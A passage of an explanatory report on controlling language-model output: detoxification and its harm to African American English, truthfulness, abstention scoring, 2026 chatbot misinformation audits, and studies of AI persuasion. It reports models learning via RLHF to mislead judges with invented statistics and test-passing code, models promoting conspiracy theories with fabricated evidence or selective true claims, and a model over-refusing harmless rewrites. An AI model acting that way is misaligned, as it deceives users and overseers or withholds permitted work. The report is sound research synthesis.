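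A higher similarity score is not always better. A system that copied an insult unchanged would score 100, while the human rewrites scored only 77. YOPO kept the most meaning but left more of its sentences toxic than DetoxLLM did.

A rewrite can lose much of the original's meaning, as one of the examples that Yu and colleagues gave the models shows. The original comment complains that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay person. The rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", is polite and grammatical but omits the complaint about how the church treats gay people.

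Yu and colleagues reduced such losses by including meaning in the training reward:

reward = λ × probability that the rewrite is non-toxic + similarity to the original

λ (lambda) sets the relative importance of the two goals. Llama was first trained on a small set of good human rewrites, then by reinforcement learning with this reward. The model had the highest combined score on ParaDetox. On a noisier set of comments, with web addresses and emojis, only 71% of its rewrites were non-toxic. It also had difficulty with implied abuse, which was rare in its training data.

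Safety training can also make a model less able to help a moderator tone down comments. With five examples in the prompt, the ordinary Llama model refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences, about a third, and without examples it refused 278. These refusals counted as failures, which is the main reason for the model's low score in the first column.

### Whose language the model loses

A model's perplexity on human-written text is a rough test of how well it handles the writers' language. Perfect control would raise the probability of every harmless text by the same factor, 1 ÷ (1 − q), where q is the original model's probability of writing harmful text. Perplexity on harmless text should therefore fall very slightly, whatever the text's dialect or subject.

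Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that it rose, and rose most for minorities. They applied four methods to the medium-sized GPT-2: further training on clean comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. They then measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets. One set was in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Another contained equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. The third contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". (They left out the filter here because it doesn't change the model's probabilities.)

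PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Some of the general increase probably came from training the methods on news-site comments instead of tweets, but that doesn't easily explain why the factor was about twice as large for tweets that mentioned minorities.

The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi's control. The ratio grew so large partly because a few words with probabilities near zero can make perplexity enormous. At GeDi's recommended strength, perplexity was almost infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison.

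A test with human raters avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues cut 50 tweets from each dialect in half and had the models continue them for 30 tokens. Three people compared each continuation with one from the untreated GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the raters found the text from every method except further training less fluent than GPT-2's, and more than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt.

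The results were consistently worse for African American English. Every method tended to change the subject, including the filter, which only selects among GPT-2's own texts. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as they did with White-Aligned prompts. One pair of prompts told the same story about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the White-Aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

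Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Labellers often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or these words as a sign of toxicity.

Raising the strength setting, ω, amplifies such errors. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a 95% chance of being harmless when it is written in one dialect and 50% in another. Control then reduces the second version's probability relative to the first by a factor of about 2 when ω is 1 and about 600 when ω is 10.

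Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of harm in the larger model that they detoxified with filters and PPLM. Their three training filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Reducing toxicity made the model worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups. They used information from Wikipedia to identify the subject of a text, so the result doesn't depend on a word list like Xu and colleagues'. They also found that a method can do well on probability-based tests of this kind and still increase bias, which is another reason to look at what the models write.

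Speakers of African American English may have to change how they write to get a useful answer from a chatbot with these faults. The chatbot may also avoid talking about some groups of people. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

They propose changing how people label comments and using training methods that are less affected by biased labels. Better labels cost more, and the best methods for correcting bias were, they warn, still far from perfect. Because the gap grew quickly with GeDi's strength, a developer can also use weaker control. Developers can also report results for each dialect separately, since an average over all users can hide poor results for a small group.

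Models still handled the dialects differently in later tests, but the tests don't show how much control contributed to the difference. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) compared texts in African American Language, another name for the dialect, with matching texts in mainstream English. The models were generally worse at predicting missing phrases in African American Language, especially verb phrases. They interpreted "ain't" and double negatives correctly, but had trouble with forms that look the same in both dialects and differ slightly in meaning. They also removed more toxic language when rewriting the dialect in mainstream English than when doing the reverse.

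These comparisons are between dialects, not between the same model with and without safety training. The 2021 studies made the second comparison, but with models that only continue text, so their figures may not apply to current assistants. To find out, researchers could give matched requests in both dialects to a current base model and its post-trained version, and have speakers of each dialect rate the replies.

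## Making truth the target

Truth is a harder target than low toxicity, because a false sentence can look like a true one. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). "Russia shelled the monastery" and "Ukraine shelled the monastery" differ by one word, and a reader can't tell from the wording alone which is true.

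Whether a sentence is true can also depend on where and when it is used. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that American registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election. A deadline that was right for one state in 2024 can be wrong for another state, or for the same state in 2026. A program that checks such sentences needs current facts as well as the text.

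Some theories of hallucination avoid this problem by defining facts without reference to the world. In a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) builds on, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it writes a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

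### Accuracy, truthfulness and calibration

In this section, an answer is accurate if it matches the world and truthful if it matches what the model represents as true. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false, which is closer to accuracy. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers it is 80% sure of are correct.

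A model can have any of these properties without the others. If every document a model learned from gives the wrong date for a battle, the model is truthful but inaccurate when it repeats that date. If a model represents the belief that broken mirrors bring bad luck as a superstition, but confirms it to please a user, the model is untruthful. A model that answers "50% likely" to every question in a quiz where half the statements are true is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true.

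The remedy for a false answer depends on its cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The word may reach the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide its spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. More reasoning can fix an error like that, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

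### Steering towards truthful answers

Activation steering can make a model more truthful only if the model already represents the truth somewhere, and there is evidence that models often do. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's activations contain signals about how accurate and how uncertain its answers are.

Inference-time intervention, the method that CausalDetox adapted for toxicity, uses such signals. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) derived the steering directions from true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Steering raised the score of Alpaca, a small chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on other questions from the same test. Stronger steering made the answers less helpful, which is expected because the test counts "No comment" as truthful.

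Steering is well suited to the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA because the training text usually contains the correction as well as the myth. It can't help when the model never learned the fact. A direction that separates true from false answers on one test may also partly reflect something else, such as how cautious an answer sounds.

An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

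### Training on factual preferences

Developers can also use DPO with pairs in which the preferred reply is the more accurate one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, produced such pairs without human labels. A model wrote several biographies of the same person, and software split each into claims. The software then estimated how many claims were right, either by checking them against Wikipedia or by measuring the model's confidence in each one. The biography that scored better on this estimate became the preferred reply. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than the standard chat version, and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions.

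A reward based on the share of correct claims can favor short, safe answers. A biography with 16 correct claims out of 20 scores 80%, but one with three safe claims, all correct, scores 100%. Training could therefore make a model write less instead of getting more facts right, so developers also need to measure how much useful information its answers still contain.

Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning can also backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

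Another approach prepares a model for users who argue with it. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes Holistic DPO, which trains a model on a balance of good and misleading attempts at persuasion. The balance matters because a model that learned only to resist persuasion would also reject users' valid corrections.

### When human approval stands in for truth

Most preference training relies on people's judgements, and people can approve a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes this mistake more common. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs.

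The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest of about 34 tests, because people checking code tended to write only two or three simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and programmers had ten for each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

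| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. After a model was trained on people's judgements of arguments, people judged its answers less accurately than chance. It invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched answers partway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' own tests.

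Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem is the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they had not simply become careless.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. The models were small and from 2023, and nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, which is why the judges were already wrong more than 40% of the time before training. Someone with an hour and a search engine would catch more errors. But ordinary users often spend less than three minutes on a reply, and stronger models answer questions that their users are less able to check.

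The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with lie detectors based on activations. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that could identify bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, with a score of 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. The probe did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval, possibly because they had no separate representation of "this is wrong" for it to find. In that case, their answers were inaccurate without being untruthful.

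### Looking things up

Retrieval gives a model facts that its weights lack. Software turns the user's question into a search, puts the passages it finds into the prompt, and has the model answer from them, usually with links to the sources. Retrieval helps most with facts that are rare or have recently changed. It also lets a developer correct an error by updating a document instead of retraining the model.

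Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but argue that it does not eliminate it. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that learned to guess will still guess. The source can also be wrong. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post analysed more than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots, covering addresses in every American county. Many errors came from incorrect information on the cited websites, which often seemed to be partly AI-written.

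Propagandists can exploit the same weakness by writing about subjects that reliable outlets have not yet covered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) warned that chatbots were absorbing Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods through such gaps. NPR cites a working paper that found more inaccurate answers where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

Even a good source may not support the sentence that cites it. NPR also reports on a study from Washington University in St. Louis that examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The study found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were invented. *Just Checking* (2025) describes an experiment by Li and Aral in which people trusted AI-written text more when it had citations, even if they were wrong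 or fabricated.

### Checking claims after writing

A system can also check its draft before showing it, which is most useful for long replies. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a reply with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a checker that splits a reply into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, searches Google for evidence and decides whether the results support it. The checker agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found the checker right in 76. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

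Like any filter, such a checker misses some false claims and removes some true ones. If it removes 80% of the false claims in the 20-claim reply and 5% of the true ones, the chance of an error-free reply rises from 36% to about 82%, but the average reply loses about one true claim.

Software can check a model's answer without any outside source by repeating the question several times. If the answers differ, the model is probably guessing. This test would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday. It can miss a popular myth, because the model may repeat the myth every time.

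Users can do something similar themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer. He finds that the second answer is usually better.

### Making "I don't know" pay

Sometimes the right response is not to answer. Developers can train models to abstain, but most standard tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A penalty for wrong answers would change that. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

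expected score = p − (1 − p) × c

from answering. If c is 0, this is positive for any p above zero, so guessing always pays. If c is 3, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. In general, answering pays only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

which is 75% when c is 3.

The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models that know the same amount. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while the second leaves 40 blank. The first wins by 70 points to 60 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but loses by −20 to 60 if each one is penalized 3 points.

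Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its scale might still rank that answer below a fair one with invented details. They therefore doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution is best for every penalty, but a model that is told the penalty can do best under all of them. Testers can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer more often, and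 makes fewer errors, as the threshold rises. They call this behavioural calibration. The model never has to state its confidence as a number, which would produce awkward sentences.

The proposal has limits. A model that is 60% accurate but acts as if it were 90% sure will still answer at a threshold of 75%, so a penalty helps only if the developer uses it to improve the model. Kalai and colleagues also admit that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. The three categories also leave out replies that can be useful, such as those that give only the part the model is sure of or ask a question.

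The results of audits of news falsehoods depend heavily on how abstention is treated. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, regularly asks chatbots about such claims. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) counted both false answers (94 of 330 replies) and non-answers (38) as failures, which gave a failure rate of 40%. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports the two separately for two August audits. The table applies the scores from the example to those figures.

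| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Remaining replies, taken as correct | 51% | 65% |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −0.03 | −0.40 |

The chatbots' failures fell from 49% to 35% on NewsGuard's combined measure, but the share of false answers almost doubled. The 2025 chatbots score worse than the 2024 ones if a false answer loses more than about 0.8 points. Part of the rise in false answers came from chatbots answering more questions, since 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 were already false.

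However, models sometimes decline to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to refute pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

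### How often chatbots misled people by accident in 2026

Several tests in 2026 measured how truthful widely used chatbots are. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" In mid-July they asked six popular chatbots with web access the 30 questions.

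On average, the chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted a reply as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, failed this test when it treated an invented magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

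The chatbots also let falsehoods go unchallenged less often than conventional search results did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" replies still contained useful context. All the questions were in English, and research that NPR cites found that models describe China's government more favourably when people ask in Chinese.

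Some products did at least as badly on ordinary facts about voting. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that researchers tested seven services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using common Google searches as questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time when asked in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

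In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared results from the developer interface and the ordinary website and found them similar.

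Other election tests gave higher figures, partly because they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI tested four chatbots on a wider range of election questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers. These figures can't show whether chatbots got better or worse during the year.

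A model that first answers correctly may change its answer during a long conversation with a misinformed user. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes how researchers tested seven models with repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to confirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Four of the seven, including GPT-4o, corrected every error when given a second chance. The research took three years, so the models were several generations old when it was published.

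A separate test of newer chatbots used facts about films and novels. In the researchers' account, published by Stuff (2026), Claude was again the most resistant to pressure, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researchers do not know why the models differ.

Whether a falsehood does harm also depends on how the chatbot delivers it. For *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new health assistant, which gave each of them false information. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational, even when it claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The experiment measured trust after a single exchange, so it doesn't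 show how many people would act on such advice.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to restore some doubt. They showed some participants a small warning icon, gave others an optional button to check the evidence, and made a third group click the button before going on. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

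## Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones

Everyone in Liao and Sundar's experiment got false information, so it can't show whether the truth would have convinced them more.

There are good reasons to expect that it would. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, and people are less gullible than many assume, since strong arguments move them more than weak ones do. If AI makes arguments almost free to produce, the side with the better arguments should gain. On the other hand, readers may respond to anything that looks like evidence. They can rarely check a statistic in the middle of a conversation, so an invented one could work as well as a real one. It could even work better, because a liar can make up exactly the fact that the argument needs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless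 it is truth constrained*, tested these two hypotheses against each other. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.)

An argument for a true conclusion can contain false claims, as when a prosecutor uses forged documents against someone who is guilty. It is also possible to argue for a false conclusion using only accurate statements, as a defence lawyer might to get a guilty client acquitted. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive arguments for true conclusions are than arguments for false ones. Some of the largest experiments address only a separate question, whether accurate claims persuade more than inaccurate ones.

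### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The first results were encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. But the AI argued only against the theories, so the study did not test whether it could argue for them just as persuasively.

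For the 2026 paper, 3,996 American adults took part in four experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two kinds of argument hard to compare. The software then randomly assigned the model to one side. Most conversations took five to ten minutes, and participants typically sent four or five messages.

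The first study used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training. The second used the standard version. In both, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it was on. In the third study, they used the standard version but told it to argue only with accurate claims. An automated fact-checker with web access scored the models' claims from 0 to 100, and the table counts those below 40 as false.

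| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. The fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true. The margins of error rule out a large average advantage for truth, since debunking could have been stronger by only up to about 1 point in the first study and 3.6 points in the second. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, as the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

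Costello and colleagues did not include a group that talked with the AI about something else, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and gave invented evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% confident and was calling for people to stand up to those in power.

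### Large shifts, corrections and ratings

True arguments had an advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to more or less abandon theirs. The same pattern appeared with newer models. The scale may explain part of the gap, because participants started at 55 on average, so more of them probably had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

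Beliefs the AI had induced were also easy to correct. For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked with a promoting model then read a warning that it had probably misled them, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Belief fell from 99% to 10% for the participant who was worried about chemtrails.

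People who were misled and then corrected still believed their theory more than people who had heard only the case against it, who ended up 12.1 points below their starting level. The gap was wider in the second study, where the corrected group ended up 3.2 points below its starting level and the other group 12.9 points below. The conditions also favoured the correction, which came immediately and from a model that had the whole earlier conversation and the instructions to mislead. Someone who reads a false argument at home may never see a correction, let alone one that goes through it claim by claim.

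In the fourth study, people who had heard the case *against* their theory also had a correcting conversation, but the effect of the original argument remained. This is also a form of truth advantage, because an accurate argument can keep its effect after a later check that would undo the effect of a false one.

Participants didn't penalise the AI for misleading them. In the first study, they rated the promoting model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking model's at 3.84. They also reported learning more new information from the promoting model and found it less adversarial, though they considered the two equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after promotion. One reason may be that participants already half believed the theory, so the promoting model was agreeing with them while the debunking model was telling them they were wrong.

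One sentence in the latest version of the paper, about all four studies combined, says that the debunking AI got the better ratings, but the abstract, the results of the first two studies and the discussion all say that the promoting AI did. The sentence probably names the wrong group, because the difference in trust it reports, 0.09 standard deviations, is the same size as the promoting AI's lead in each of the first two studies.

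Costello and colleagues also examined which people were easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their views more, in whichever direction the model argued, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The third study used a truth constraint, an instruction that a model argue only with accurate claims. The prompt no longer allowed the model to invent evidence, and said it must always use accurate and truthful arguments and aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Promotion became much weaker, raising belief by 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before.

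Because of the constraint, the model didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. The constraint also made the model less persuasive when it did follow its instructions.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much each effect contributed. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in 14.8% of conversations but rose by an average of 4.6 points overall, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2%. The standard model without the constraint had raised belief by 11.9 points. The constraint therefore reduced the average rise by 7.3 points, of which about 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model changed sides. Costello and colleagues attribute the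 drop largely to the model changing sides, but by this calculation its weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

The third study also comes closest to testing the first hypothesis directly, because both sides had to argue honestly. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out the theories that the model would have refused to promote. Promotion was 3.1 points weaker than debunking, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 6 points. This suggests that arguing for the truth has a modest advantage when neither side may lie. However, the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the result is only just statistically significant.

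A truth constraint, like steering towards truthful answers, works only if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. GPT-4o evidently had enough information about these theories to make far fewer false claims when told to, but the same instruction might help less with a rumour that began last week.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

Under the truth constraint, promoting the theories still raised belief in them, though nearly all were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side so that they imply something false.

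A chatbot could try to persuade someone that aircraft are spraying the population by using only true claims. It could say that the US Army released a chemical over American cities in the 1950s without telling residents what it was, that several governments pay for aircraft to seed clouds, and that jet exhaust contains particles. None of this shows that the white trails behind airliners are anything but condensation, yet a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find nothing to correct. The warning about the contraceptive pill misled people in the same way, probably unintentionally.

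Paltering seems to account for much of the effect even when the model was free to lie. Most of the claims in the promoting conversations were accurate in all three studies. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, not far from the averages for all promoting conversations. The model chose its own claims, so theories that are easy to defend honestly may be overrepresented in that quarter. Still, the model could promote a false theory without making many false claims.

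A simple example shows why better evidence gives true arguments so little advantage in a short conversation. Suppose 100 known facts bear on a theory, 80 against it and 20 for it. A random 12 of these facts would include about ten against the theory, but a model promoting the theory can choose which facts to use. GPT-4o made about 12 specific, checkable claims per conversation, so the promoting model could use only supporting facts and still have eight left over. The true side would keep some advantage, because the best 12 facts out of 80 are likely to be stronger than the best 12 out of 20. In a much longer conversation, the promoting model would run out of supporting facts.

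Paltering is therefore hard to prevent with the methods in the last section, because they check or reward single claims, and paltering misleads through the selection of claims. Costello and colleagues distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion, and find that the two may be only weakly related. A rule against paltering would have to depend on whether a well-informed person would come away from the whole reply with the same impression as the reader.

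### Four newer models

The fourth study replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models available at the time. The researchers left the developers' safeguards on but again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows how far each model moved belief in the direction it was told to argue. The last two columns cover only the conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory.

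| Model | Promoting | Debunking | Tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | much stronger than promoting | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude was somewhat better at promoting the theories and Gemini at debunking them, while Grok was about equally good at both, so these three models showed no consistent advantage for true arguments either. Their effects were larger than GPT-4o's, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much per conversation.

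When promoting a theory, Claude made a smaller share of false claims than Gemini or Grok, less than half of either's, yet it raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people assigned to hear the case for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less. GPT-5.2 had no truth constraint in its prompt, so the behaviour must have come from OpenAI's own training or safeguards. This shows that a highly capable model can resist such instructions, but not which part of the training was responsible or how GPT-5.2 would respond to someone who kept trying different prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which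 may behave differently.

### What people would post

In the same study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and said how likely they would be to share each. Five language models rated whether each post supported or opposed the theory. The researchers counted people as willing to post if they rated their likelihood of sharing above 50 out of 100.

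Debunking the theory changed what people were willing to post much more than promoting it did. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When the models were told to promote the theory, willingness to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. It fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. In the conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking still had about three times as much effect as promotion.

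Changes in belief can't fully explain the difference, because promotion and debunking had moved belief by similar amounts. The difference was also just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved in the direction the AI argued. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. A participant who has gone from 50% to 70% confident that the moon landing was faked may still not want to say so in front of coworkers.

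The posts were imaginary because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories. They cite evidence that people's stated intentions to share predict reasonably well what they actually share. But the result covers only what people share after being persuaded. Someone who privately believes a false theory may still vote differently or decide not to vaccinate their children because of it.

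### Selecting for persuasion

The next experiments were about political opinions, where there is often no agreed true side, so they can show whether inaccurate *claims* persuade better, but not whether false conclusions do. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of people who'd had no such conversation. They also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

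One method the researchers tested was best-of-k selection. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. In the main test, two open Llama models wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The procedure did not reward or penalise accuracy.

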